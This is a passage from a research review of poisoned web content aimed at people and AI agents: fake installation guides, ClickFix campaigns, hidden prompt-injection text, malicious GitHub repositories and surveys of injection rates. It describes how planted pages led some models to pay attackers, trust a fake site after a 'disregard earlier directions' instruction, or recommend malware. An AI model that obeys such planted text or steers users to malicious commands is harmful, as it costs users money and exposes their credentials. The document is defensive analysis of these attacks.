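Brand owners later used the same weakness. They bought a counterfeit product, saw which bank took the payment and complained to the card network. Thomas and colleagues report that persistent complaints in 2011 and 2012 disrupted payments for months, and that banks sometimes kept more than $1 million of a seller's money. One affiliate wrote on a Russian forum that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Sellers responded by screening out suspected test buyers and dropping the products of brands that complained.

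Closing a single account may not achieve much. In the four months after their study, Levchenko and colleagues saw many programmes change banks, almost always to another bank already on the study's list. Pressure therefore has to reach most of the willing banks at about the same time. The researchers suggested that American card issuers could apply it by refusing certain payments to those banks.

Fake antivirus programmes closed abruptly in 2011, after banks and police froze their payments. Around the same time, defenders dismantled Conficker, a network of infected computers that spread the software, so it's unclear how much the frozen payments contributed to the closures.

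### Stolen credentials and cryptocurrency

A password thief doesn't need a merchant account, but may struggle to get the money out. Banks can reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules" to forward cash or receive goods bought with stolen cards. In Herley's model, a stolen bank password counts as a failure if the thief can't move the money irreversibly. Selling the password passes this problem to the buyer, who will pay less for accounts that are hard to empty.

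Some thieves do cash out on a large scale. In one case that Thomas and colleagues describe, criminals used duplicated cards to withdraw over $45 million from cash machines within hours. They add that researchers know little about how thieves usually cash out, so nobody can say whether mules are as scarce as willing banks were. Thieves can also avoid the need for mules by using a stolen card to rent cloud computers and mine cryptocurrency, which they keep even after the card's owner gets a refund.

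Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, avoids the acquiring banks. CryptoLocker, which spread in 2013 and 2014, demanded $100–400 in bitcoin or prepaid vouchers. Press reports said it had over 500,000 victims, 1.3% of whom paid a total of about $3 million. That is roughly $460 each, more than the ransom, so at least one of these figures is wrong. Still, the reports suggest that thousands of ordinary people managed to pay without a card.

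Cryptocurrency moves the bottleneck to the exchanges that convert it into ordinary money. Thomas and colleagues note that investigators can sometimes identify the people behind transactions from the public payment records, and that governments had begun to require exchanges to check customers' identities. Of 40 bitcoin exchanges in one survey, 18 had shut down. In 2015 most sellers of criminal services still preferred PayPal or WebMoney, a Russian payment system, but that was early in cryptocurrency's history and is weak evidence of what they prefer now.

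Stealing cryptocurrency directly may be the simplest option for an attacker who poisons installation guides. If the malware finds the keys to a victim's wallet, the thief can transfer the coins at once, and no bank can reverse the payment.

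## Case reports of fake instruction pages

People who open an installation guide already expect to run a command, so an attacker who fakes the guide only has to change the command. Since late 2025, security companies have reported many attacks of this kind, first on people and then on agents. Unlike crawls, these reports show which instructions a page contained and sometimes who followed them. The companies also sell protection against the attacks, so their claims about scale and novelty call for more caution. Their technical findings are probably reliable, because they usually publish file fingerprints and domain names that rivals can check.

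### ClickFix and InstallFix

Malwarebytes' *Fake Claude search results lure Mac users into ClickFix attack* (2026) describes ClickFix, a trick that gets people to infect their own computers. In the classic version, a web page shows a fake CAPTCHA or error message with instructions to fix it by pasting a command into a terminal, a window for typing commands to the computer. The command downloads malware, usually an infostealer, which sends passwords and other private data to the attacker.

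Push Security's *InstallFix* describes a variant without a fake error. Attackers copied the installation page for Claude Code, including its branding and sidebar, and changed only the commands. Installing from the genuine page also involves pasting a one-line command that downloads and runs a script, so the fake page looked normal. Clicking anything else took visitors to Anthropic's real site, where they could carry on without noticing. The Windows command installed Amatera, an infostealer that criminals rent by subscription.

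The attackers bought Google ads for searches such as "Claude Code install", and Push found no other route to the pages. According to Push, search engines lead people to four in five of the ClickFix pages it intercepts. That figure probably overstates the role of search, because Push sells browser-based protection and doesn't see links that email filters have already removed.

Push doesn't say how many people ran the command, but other researchers saw the same campaign. Cohen (2026) described the ads in March 2026, four days after Push did, and a month later Expel's *InstallFix* called fake Claude Code guides commonplace.

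Attackers also buy ads that reach people who are troubleshooting. 404 Media's *A Top Google Search Result for Claude Plugins Was Planted by Hackers* reports that a reader came across an apparently malicious site while trying to connect Claude Code's GitHub plugin to a GitHub account. Hackers had paid to put the site at the top of Google's results. A coding agent might well run a similar search when a plugin fails to log in.

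### Imitations of Gemini CLI and Claude Code

EclecticIQ's *SEO poisoning campaign leverages Gemini and Claude Code impersonation to deliver infostealer* (2026) covers a separate campaign, which first imitated Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding tool. The attack worked like this:

1. A developer searches Google for the official installation page.
2. A lookalike site appears above the real one and offers a single command for PowerShell, a Windows command language.
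3. The command opens a hidden window, which runs an infostealer in memory without saving it to disk.
4. The same command installs the genuine Gemini CLI from Google's official package.

The developer sees ordinary progress bars and ends up with a working tool, so neither a person nor an agent would discover the attack by testing the tool.

The infostealer collected browser passwords, settings for remote-access software, and session cookies for workplace programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. A session cookie keeps a user logged in, so a thief who has one doesn't need the password or the second login step. The attackers could also send further commands to an infected computer.

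EclecticIQ traced one of the fake Claude Code sites to its server and found more than 30 related domains. Some imitated Node.js, a programming tool, or the password manager KeePassXC. The fake Node.js guide told visitors to install it through Chocolatey, a package manager for Windows, but the command fetched its script from a fake Chocolatey site. The real Node.js can be installed through Chocolatey, so someone who checked only the installation method would have found nothing odd.

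An independent researcher gave the first public warning on 21 April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Gemini and Claude Code Sites Spread Infostealers Through SEO Poisoning*. The attackers had begun setting up domains in early March, so some of their pages may have been online for about seven weeks before the warning. EclecticIQ attributes the pages' high search ranking to search poisoning but doesn't say which methods the attackers used, how long the pages stayed on top, or how many victims there were. It infers from domain endings such as .co.uk, which are weak evidence, that the attackers mainly wanted British and American victims.

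### Malicious guides on AI companies' own domains

ChatGPT, Grok and Claude let users publish a conversation at a public address on the chatbot maker's website. An attacker can get the chatbot to write a guide that contains a malicious command, publish the chat and steer searchers to it. The visitor sees a genuine domain with a valid security certificate.

Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* documents an infection from December 2025. A Mac user searched Google for how to clear disk space, and two shared chats appeared near the top, one on ChatGPT's site and one on Grok's. The user opened the ChatGPT one, pasted in its "safe system cleanup" command and typed their password when prompted. The command installed AMOS, an infostealer that also replaces certain cryptocurrency wallet apps with fakes that ask for the owner's recovery phrase. Gatekeeper, the macOS feature that checks downloaded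 apps, doesn't inspect pasted commands. Huntress reworded the search in several ways and got the same poisoned results.

Accounts differ on how the chats reached the top of the search results. Huntress attributed their position to search poisoning and wrote that they surfaced "organically", but also that they appeared above the organic results, which is where Google puts ads. Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) calls them ads in its title, and Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* says the user clicked a sponsored link. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface*, published in August 2026, mentions search poisoning in one paragraph and compares the case to attacks through sponsored results in the next. Ads seem more likely, in which case an agent using an ad-free search API would not have received these links.

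Later cases more clearly involved ads. AdGuard's *Claude-linked Google ads dupe macOS users into installing malware* describes a fake guide to Homebrew, a package manager for Macs, in February 2026. The attackers published it as an artifact, a small web page that a user makes with Claude and can host on claude.ai, and bought ads for searches such as "brew install". Anthropic took down one page 16 hours after AdGuard reported it, but AdGuard later found another still online. By 13 February the attackers were using the same trick on Evernote, a note-taking service. AdGuard benefits from blaming ads because it sells ad blockers, but Huntress, which doesn't sell them, also recommends using an ad blocker.

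Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* has the longest record, following one operation from 8 April to 14 June 2026. The attackers bought Google ads aimed at people looking for Mac clean-up utilities or for AI tools such as Claude and ChatGPT Codex. At first they sent visitors to free pages on the hosting service GitLab, using 92 hostnames. In May they began publishing their guides as shared chats on claude.ai, and by late May all the activity Trend Micro saw was there. The command in the guides installed MacSync, another infostealer, unless the Mac had a Russian keyboard layout.

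Anthropic banned the accounts responsible, disabled the chats and said it was adding further protections. In July, a Huntress customer came across the same kind of page. Huntress' *How a Google Search for Claude Led to MacSync* reports that the customer searched for how to install Claude on a Mac, clicked a sponsored result and reached a chat whose author had chosen the display name "Apple Support".

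In a different campaign that month, people who searched Bing for Claude's desktop app found an artifact on claude.ai with a download button that led to malware called SectopRAT. The page carried Anthropic's standard notice that the content was user-generated and unverified. Anthropic had removed the page by 22 July, but Huntress kept seeing incidents into August that used the same outside server to deliver the malware.

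### How many people these pages infected

The reports count different things, and most of the large numbers aren't infections.

| Report | Number given | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Huntress, December 2025 | 1 | A confirmed infection |
| AdGuard, February 2026 | About 25,000 | Views, according to counters on two malicious pages |
| Push, March 2026 | None | – |
| EclecticIQ, May 2026 | None | – |
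| Trend Micro, April to June 2026 | "Over 2,000 victims" | About 2,500 recorded visits |
| Huntress, July 2026, shared chat | 1 | A confirmed infection |
| Huntress, July 2026, Bing | More than 29 | Organisations that the campaign "hit" |

AdGuard says nobody can know how many of the views led someone to run the command. At a hypothetical rate of 1%, the two pages would have infected about 250 computers. The view counts may also include repeat visits and visits by researchers.

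Trend Micro is less careful, calling visitors to the fake pages victims and even "confirmed victims", although its figures only count visits and don't show how many visitors pasted the command. Nearly a third of the visits came from Taiwan. Trend Micro takes this as a sign that the attackers aimed their ads there, but it might also reflect where the company has customers.

The numbers could also be too low. A security company mostly sees what happens to its own customers, so for each infection Huntress handled, there may be many that nobody reported.

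Trend Micro recorded 337 visits to at least 61 shared chats in the last wave, an average of fewer than six per chat, which suggests that the attackers worked cheaply. Publishing another chat costs almost nothing, so deleting them one at a time probably hurts this attacker even less than losing domains hurt the online pharmacies. The ads are the larger expense, and the attackers need working advertising accounts to buy them.

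### Two sites with hidden text for agents

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, describes two websites containing text written for AI systems. One posed as documentation for a made-up Python library with a name similar to a popular one's. The page's author filled it with keywords about installing the library and fixing its errors, and Zscaler shows the page at the top of the search results.

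That ranking is less impressive if the search was for the library's name, because hardly anyone else has a reason to write about a library that doesn't exist. An agent would presumably search for the name only after seeing it elsewhere. It might see it on GitHub, where the attacker had ten repositories (project pages) linked to similar sites, including one named after the library.

The page presented a $3 developer licence as the fix for a missing-licence error. The attacker repeated this claim where visitors wouldn't see it, in structured data, which websites normally provide to help search engines interpret a page, and in text positioned off the edge of the screen. An agent could pay by card through a link to the payment company Stripe or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the attacker's wallet. The page then displayed a fake key. People who opened the page saw the same payment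 options, so the attacker could cheat them as well.

Part of the text is hidden, but this is closer to an altered step than to an override instruction. Some software requires a paid licence, so an agent trying to get the library working might accept the payment as a normal setup step.

Zscaler's research director, Amit Banker, told SC Media that the attackers may have kept payments between $1 and $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. Small payments also limit what the attackers can earn. A thousand $3 payments would bring in $3,000 before fees, and Stripe could close the account long before then.

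There is no evidence that any agent paid outside a test. The attacker's wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler suggests that the payments may have come from earlier attacks. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, has a machine-written summary stating that the two campaigns caused financial losses, although Zscaler documents none.

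Zscaler tested how agents would respond by building one with tools for browsing and payment. It told the agent to work independently, removed all spending limits and ran it in a sandbox with no real money. Four of the 26 models it tried made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of these was a leading model by the end of 2026. Zscaler doesn't say how many times it ran each model, so a model that refused once might pay on another attempt. Because the agent had no spending limits, the test also can't show how often a real harness would have stopped the payment.

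The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text told language models to disregard their earlier directions, treat the fake site as the official one and rank it first for searches such as whether DeBank is safe. The text didn't ask for money, but it could lead an agent to recommend the site to its user, or to save the false claim and rely on it later.

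For this site, Zscaler gave the 26 models the text of several pages and asked which addresses they could trust for DeBank. When the official site was among the pages, every model rejected the fake. When the models saw other sources but not the official site, only GPT-5.4 accepted the fake. When they saw only the fake, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it. Zscaler reports this as 2 failures out of 26, but the failures came from two separate tests, one in each. Zscaler also concludes that having a known-good page for comparison helps, which is plausible, but the difference between no failures and one is too small to show it.

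Attackers did publish these pages, and the pages fooled some models in Zscaler's sandbox tests. This is a narrower finding than the "measurable real-world impact" that Zscaler says its tests demonstrate.

### FakeGit

FakeGit originally targeted people. Trend Micro's *AI-Assisted Fake GitHub Repositories Fuel SmartLoader and LummaStealer Distribution* (March 2025) describes GitHub repositories that posed as game cheats and cracked software to spread SmartLoader, a program that installs other malware.

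In 2026 the attackers also began using fake AI tools as bait. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) counts about 7,600 malicious repositories across about 6,600 GitHub profiles. More than 800 of the repositories posed as Skills (packages that give an agent a new ability) or MCP servers (programs that connect an agent to an outside service such as Gmail).

The attackers copied genuine projects and published some of them under profile names that differed from a real developer's by one character. The README's instructions were to download a ZIP file, extract it and run the program inside. Running it started SmartLoader, which installed an infostealer called StealC. Island also found more than 600 listings for these repositories in public catalogues of AI tools, and some catalogues had copied the README, including its download link. Island couldn't tell whether the attackers had submitted the listings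 or the catalogues had collected them automatically.

Others have reported parts of the same activity. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security firm Straiker and the website Derp.ca had already described fake MCP servers spreading this malware. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used 10,000 Fake GitHub Repositories to Spread Trojan Malware* covers a similar collection of copied projects.

Island reports 14 million downloads of 335 files. Techzine's *Fake GitHub projects lure AI agents into malware* explains that this figure is the number of download requests GitHub recorded, including automated downloads, requests from security scanners and repeated requests. Island does not say how many computers were infected.

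Island also tested whether AI systems would find the malicious repositories without being given a link. The source for the last test in this table is Techzine, which drew on BleepingComputer's reporting.

| System | Task | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one run | Find a free Skill for cinematic prompts and give installation instructions | Recommended a genuine repository, but offered the malicious one as an alternative and repeated its instructions |
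| Claude Code, other runs | The same | Noticed the suspicious contents and refused to recommend the repository |
| Gemini | Give a link to a free Walmart MCP server | Put the malicious repository first |
| ChatGPT | The same | Listed it among three options and called it the best place to start |
| Claude Code, separate test | Not stated | Copied the repository and downloaded its files, then noticed warning signs and stopped before running the malware |

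No agent ran the malware. In the first four rows, a user would still have had to follow the link or the instructions. The Hacker News goes beyond this evidence when it describes an agent doing the attacker's bidding "without any intervention from a human user". However, Island asked only for links and instructions in those tests, so they don't show whether the agents would have refused to install the software if asked. Techzine also reports the researchers as saying that the run that stopped doesn't show how reliably coding agents detect such attacks.

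The tests are more informative about retrieval. Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended a repository that had only five stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. Few people look for a free Walmart MCP server, and the repository may have had few genuine competitors. Island also presumably chose its prompts knowing which malicious repositories existed, and it doesn't say how many other prompts it tried. Its results show that agents can find these pages unaided, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

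Island, which sells a browser for businesses, calls the technique AgentBaiting and says the attackers built their AI-themed repositories for agents to find, but it offers little evidence of that intent. The instructions that Claude Code repeated included clicking past a security warning and following a setup wizard, which suits a person better than an agent working in a terminal. The attackers may have chosen AI tools because many people want them, just as many want game cheats. Attackers still use game cheats as bait, too. In December 2026, *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described pages that led visitors to an infostealer.

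Even if the attackers meant to fool only people, agents can help the attack succeed. Someone who would have scrolled past a repository with only five stars may trust it after ChatGPT recommends it. Push mentions a similar case, in which Bing's AI search results promoted fake installers for OpenClaw, an AI agent.

### Why infections through agents are hard to spot

None of these reports documents an agent that ran malware or lost money outside a test, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Huntress first noticed the December infection because of what AMOS did on the Mac, then traced it to a Google search. If an agent had found the guide through a search API and run the same command, the malware would have behaved in much the same way, but the search would not have appeared in the user's browser history. An investigator would have had to think of looking in the harness's logs. Island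 advises companies to monitor downloads and commands started by agents as closely as those from browsers. Until that is routine, some infections that began with an agent will probably be recorded as ordinary malware cases with an unknown source.

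## Surveys of the live web and of search results

Unlike case reports, which start with a page that somebody has already noticed, surveys check a large number of pages or searches and count the bad ones, so they can give a rate. Several research teams have searched web pages for text addressed to AI systems, and most of what they found was pranks or attempts by site owners to keep bots away. AIR, a security company, instead sent search services the kinds of queries that coding agents make, and about one search in 70 returned known malicious content.

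### Counting text addressed to AI

Khodayari and colleagues worked mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition in three stages. This portion contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

1. They collected typical injection phrases from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, then swapped in synonyms to reach the 3,963 phrases mentioned earlier.
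2. A program checked every page for all the phrases at once and found 27,860 matches.
3. Two reviewers removed tutorials, code samples and articles that only quoted an injection. They grouped similar matches so that one decision could cover many pages, and looked at the remaining doubtful ones individually.

More than half of the original matches were false alarms. Removing them left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts. About eight in every million pages and one in every 87,000 hosts contained an injection.

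The reviewers automatically accepted any match in an HTTP header, the technical information that a server sends before a page and that browsers don't display. They reasoned that such a phrase is very unlikely to appear in a header by accident, which seems right.

The team also searched for the same phrases on Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers, which raised the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. The larger total is useful for studying what people write but not for estimating how common injections are, because the extra cases were found by searching for the phrases directly. An instruction for AI systems to repeat a fixed piece of text forever appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts, which suggests a single operator or a server configuration that many people copied.

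Much of the injections' wording is repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues replaced details such as numbers with placeholders and grouped injections that shared most of their words, which produced 363 templates. Of these, 54 cover 95% of cases, and they conclude that defenders could achieve a lot by targeting these few. However, they found the injections by searching for known phrases, which would miss any injection worded in a completely new way, so some of the repetition must come from the method.

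The table shows the main aims that the researchers inferred. One injection can have several.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Make the AI system produce garbage, such as random numbers | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Promote a website, product or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
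| Get it to run or repeat a destructive command | 157 | 24 |
| Extract secrets or the developer's instructions | 13 | 10 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |

Most of these injections seem to come from a dispute between website owners and the companies that scrape their pages. Site operators wrote 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl data. Another 18% were in material that other people supplied to a site, such as job adverts, and fewer than 2% were in users' comments and posts. There was therefore little evidence of attackers trying to reach agents through forum answers, at least in wording that the filter could recognise.

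Only the 157 destructive commands, about 1% of the total, could do much harm to an agent with access to a terminal or database. These are more likely to be vandalism or jokes than organised crime, because deleting a stranger's files makes no money.

The researchers looked up old copies of the affected pages and found that 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained an injection. This figure doesn't show how long a typical injection lasts, because it leaves out injections that disappeared before October 2025. In January 2026, the team revisited pages with injections in the main HTML and found that about a third of the injections were gone. Some had been in job adverts and other listings that had since closed.

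### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether planted text works by taking 100 distinct injections and asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs, and the researchers inspected every output by hand.

The format made a large difference. Models obeyed 3.9% of the time when they received plain text, 1.1% when they received HTML or a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2% when they received the server's entire raw response. HTML includes the markup that hides a line from human readers, which presumably helps a model detect the problem, whereas in plain text the hidden line looks like any other. About a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw ones failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model, so the low figures for the longer formats are partly misleading.

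Small models reading plain text obeyed the planted instruction at the highest rate, 8%. Closed models such as OpenAI's GPT series obeyed in only 5 of 800 runs across all formats, and pointed out the injection in a quarter of those 800 runs. In six runs across all the models, the model warned about the planted instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

Plain text is probably the most relevant format for search-using agents, since their tools often extract the text before passing it to the model. But extraction also discards headers and comments, and about 70% of the injections were in places like these that browsers don't display. The researchers don't report excluding injections that extraction had removed. If they didn't exclude them, some injections never reached the model in the plain-text tests, and the model followed those that did at a higher rate than the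 reported figure.

These rates are weak evidence about agents that follow how-to pages. The models had no tools and only had to write a summary, so an instruction to produce random numbers was obviously out of place.

### Google, Forcepoint and Unit 42

In April 2026 Google published a similar scan of several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each containing 2–3 billion pages. It searched for common phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and had people review the remaining matches. It found mostly pranks, attempts to deter bots or promote businesses, and harmless guidance on summarising a page. One site tried to trap AI visitors by sending them to a page that never finishes loading.

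Google also found some injections meant to steal data or delete files, but it judged them unsophisticated. Most seemed to come from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking. Google saw few signs of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google interprets this as growing interest among attackers, but it gives no counts. Without them, readers can't rule out chance, which could easily explain an increase from 25 cases to 33 but not one from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for differences in size between the monthly editions.

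The security company Forcepoint published its findings in the same week. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes examples that the company's researchers found while hunting for threats on live websites. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, the attackers' aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing API keys, the passwords that programs use to access online services. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* explains that Forcepoint also relied on telltale phrases. The ten examples prove that such pages exist, but readers can't calculate how common they are without knowing how many pages Forcepoint searched.

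*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes injections as "actively weaponized". Its most elaborate example is a scam advert for military glasses, on a page that tries 24 times to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advert. The scammer hid some of these attempts in invisible text, encoded others, and repeated the demand in several languages. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack fooled a real advert checker.

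Unit 42 and Google describe similar pages, but Unit 42 sounds much more alarmed, partly because its severity ratings reflect the harm an injection would do if it worked, regardless of how likely it is to work. It therefore gives its top rating, "critical", to a hidden comment telling AI systems to delete their database. Google found pages with the same aim and mostly attributed them to pranks and experiments. Unit 42 gives its second-highest rating to a script that tells AI systems to sign users up for a paid plan. The script and the payment page seem to belong to the same service, so this may be pushy marketing.

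The article also shows how hard it is to classify text addressed to AI. Unit 42 put a notice at the top telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes. The surveys were counting roughly this kind of text, instructions to machines in web pages.

### Phrase filters can't find altered steps

Khodayari and colleagues, Google and Forcepoint all began by searching for telltale phrases, which an altered step in a guide need not contain. Among the pages in the case reports, a filter for such phrases would probably catch the fake DeBank site that Zscaler found, because its hidden text included an instruction for models to disregard earlier directions. The filter would have no basis for flagging the copied Claude Code installation page, the fake Gemini CLI guide or the READMEs in the FakeGit campaign. Those are the pages that spread malware, and they are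 worded much like genuine guides.

Adding phrases to the filter wouldn't solve the problem, because any phrase common in malicious guides would also be common in good ones. Even if the filter matched an altered step, the later checks would remove it. Khodayari and colleagues treated tutorials, documentation and blocks of code as recurring false alarms. Google asked Gemini whether the suspicious text was part of the document's narrative or out of place. An altered step usually sits in a block of code in a tutorial, where it looks as if it belongs. Both rules were sensible for finding overrides, but they make the surveys even less informative about poisoned guides.

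Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound on explicit injections and say the number of other injections is unknown. They also identify cloaking aimed at particular AI agents as a gap. Their low rate is therefore evidence only that explicit override instructions are rare on the open web.

To count altered steps, researchers would have to extract the commands, package names and download links from guides and check where each one leads. That would be slow for a billion pages but practical for the few thousand that agents are most likely to retrieve.

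### What search APIs returned for coding queries

AIR's WebSec Benchmark, published on 23 November 2026, comes closer to this. *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AIR looked for misspelled package names and fake documentation as well as prompt injection. AIR sent 4,719 queries to eight search APIs (Brave, Exa, Firecrawl, Nimble, Parallel, Perplexity, Tavily and You.com) and examined over 282,000 results.

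AIR wrote these queries, though Faisal calls them "real coding-agent queries". Its researchers started with 8,684 recorded sessions in which open-source coding agents fixed real problems on GitHub. They kept the 850 sessions with the most searches and made up 50 likely queries for each, about debugging errors, installing packages and choosing libraries.

That makes 42,500 queries, nine times as many as AIR used, and Faisal doesn't explain how it cut the list. Removing near-duplicates would have been harmless, but keeping the queries that seemed most likely to return something bad would have inflated the results. Choosing the sessions with the most searching probably also favoured unusual problems, for which good pages are scarce.

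Sending 4,719 queries to eight services makes 37,752 searches, and 534 of these returned content already known to be malicious. Each search returned an average of seven or eight results, so the rate of malicious content depends on whether it is calculated per query, per search or per result.

| Unit | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 534 of 37,752 | 1.4% |
| Results, if each bad search had one bad result | 534 of 282,000 | 0.19% |
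| Queries, if no query failed on more than one service | 534 of 4,719 | 11.3% |

The first row must be the right reading of the headline figure, because Faisal gives rates of 0.8% to 2.2% for the individual services, and 1.4% is in the middle of that range. The result rate could be higher than 0.19%, since some searches may have returned several bad pages. The query rate is a maximum, because the same query may have failed on several services.

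The benchmark's larger headline figure, 1,026, is the number of times the services returned "malicious or risky" content. Almost half of these were therefore only "risky", a term Faisal doesn't define. It might cover an abandoned domain that an attacker could buy but hasn't, or a page with suspicious wording.

Faisal also doesn't define "known-malicious" or say whose list or scanner was used to identify it. A page that offers malware would surely count, but so might a forum thread that warns readers about a malicious package and gives its address. Google had this problem in its early searches, where most matches came from educational material about prompt injection. Faisal reports that AIR's query set and scanner are not yet public, so outsiders can't check how many of the 534 cases were of this kind.

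AIR found a page, linked to a repository known as SolanaCry, that was built to rank first for queries about cryptocurrency projects. The download link was already dead, but AIR recovered the malware from a web archive and connected it to earlier campaigns. The page was clearly malicious when it was made, but an agent that followed the dead link would not have been infected. The benchmark may include other results that were once dangerous but no longer work.

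AIR fetched each page twice to detect cloaking, identifying itself once as an AI agent and once as a browser. This catches sites that choose which page to show based on the visitor's user-agent string. The commercial cloaking software described earlier also recognises visitors by their IP addresses, so it could have shown AIR a clean page both times.

Faisal emphasises that all eight services returned malicious content, but that was almost inevitable in a test this large. A service that returned it in only one search in a thousand would still have had about a 99% chance of doing so at least once in 4,719 searches. The per-service rates are more informative because they differ by a factor of almost three, so the choice of service may matter. AIR also ranks the services on a separate index, which shows a fourfold gap, but Faisal doesn't give the formula.

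AIR has a commercial reason to find danger in what agents read. Its website, where it published *Plugin4Shell* about a flaw in coding-agent plugins, offers scanners for agents and their add-ons. This doesn't justify dismissing the benchmark, and the 1.4% figure is not implausible. But until AIR releases its data or somebody repeats the test, it's best to treat the figure as a rough estimate from one interested party.

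If the estimate is about right, an agent that ran 50 independent searches would have about an even chance of receiving known malicious content at least once. Real searches within a task aren't independent, because they concern the same software, so malicious results would be more concentrated, with several in some tasks and none in most.

A test by the security company Netcraft gives some support to the general finding. *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports that in June 2026 Netcraft asked four AI answer engines nearly 3,000 questions about brands' web pages, and some of the links they recommended led to live sites that attackers controlled. In similar research in 2025, most of the wrong links led to unclaimed or parked domains that the models had made up. Netcraft tested searches for brands, so its results can't confirm AIR's rate for coding queries.

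### Expired domains that still appear in results

A month before the benchmark, AIR published a smaller survey of abandoned websites. When the owner of a domain stops paying for it, the site disappears, but a search service may keep listing its pages. Anyone can then register the domain and put a new page at the old address. AIR calls this a "web hole". The attacker doesn't have to hack a site or build up a page's rank, because the old page already has one.

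AIR tried about 2,000 queries that an agent might plausibly send and checked roughly 6,500 sites from the results. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Web Hole attack targets AI agents via abandoned sites* that 36 of the domains, or about one site in 180, were unregistered and available to buy. One of the names closely resembled that of Stack Overflow, a popular forum for programmers.

Antipov (2026), in *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит*, adds that two of the domains came up for long-tail queries, one about a Python error and the other about a feature of AngularJS, an old framework for building websites. Antipov also notes that AIR offers no evidence of mass attacks through such domains. The 36 sites were empty when AIR checked them, so the survey measures the opportunity for such attacks.

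A lapsed domain's usefulness to an attacker would depend on how the agent gets its pages. An agent that fetches live pages would see the attacker's text as soon as it went up, while the search service still ranked the address by its old content. An agent that reads from a cache, as Codex does by default, would continue to see the old text until the crawler returned. The search service might then also notice the change and lower the page's rank. AIR didn't register the domains and measure how long they kept their places, so the survey doesn't show how many visits an attacker would get.

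Unit 42 has measured a related opportunity for attackers, which it calls phantom squatting. Its researchers asked two language models for web addresses connected with 913 brands. They got 2.1 million addresses, of which more than 13,000 were malicious. They also found about 250,000 made-up domains that nobody had registered. An attacker could buy some of these and wait for a model to invent the same address again. Anthropic's fetch tool opens only addresses already in the conversation, so it should block many such visits, but not visits to expired domains that appear in search results.

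### Why the crawls and the search test disagree

At least 0.19% of AIR's results were malicious, more than 200 times the 0.0008% of pages in which Khodayari and colleagues found an injection. Both figures could be accurate, because the two surveys counted almost entirely different things. Khodayari and colleagues counted messages to machines, most of which would do no lasting damage. AIR counted six categories of malicious content, only one of which was prompt injection. Much of what it found may have been ordinary malware meant for people, but Faisal doesn't say how many cases were in each category.

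A crawl also gives every page equal weight, whether or not anyone finds it. Search results give more weight to pages that rank well, and criminals work hard to rank well. Someone who hides text to annoy scrapers has no reason to compete for searches about installing software. Khodayari and colleagues found that injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains and concentrated on those ranked between 100,000 and one million.

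Repetition probably widens the gap further, because one malicious page can appear in many searches, particularly when up to 50 queries concern the same task and eight services search the same web. AIR's 534 cases could come from hundreds of pages or from a few dozen, and Faisal doesn't give the number of pages. A few heavily poisoned topics, such as cryptocurrency, might account for most of the cases, much as a few queries did in the old drug crawls.

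The search test is the better guide to what an attacker can expect, but its 1.4% figure combines every campaign AIR's scanner recognised, whereas the retrieval rate q in the earlier profit formula is for a single campaign. The agent may also open only one of the results. If it chose at random, it would open a known malicious page about once in every 530 searches. For agents that receive page text along with the results, the rate would be closer to one in 70.

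## Experiments on what agents retrieve and carry out

Researchers plant poisoned pages in a controlled setting and count how often the attack works on agents. Many of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, which their makers have since replaced, so the success rates are out of date. Comparisons within an experiment, such as between harnesses, may hold up better.

### Short edits to pages that already rank

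If a page that already ranks in search results accepts text from strangers, an attacker can add text there instead of getting a new page to rank. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). Deep-research agents run many searches on one question and then write a report with citations. The researchers asked 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a Comcast subscription or choosing antivirus software. Three open-source agents, all using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, searched Google through a search API.

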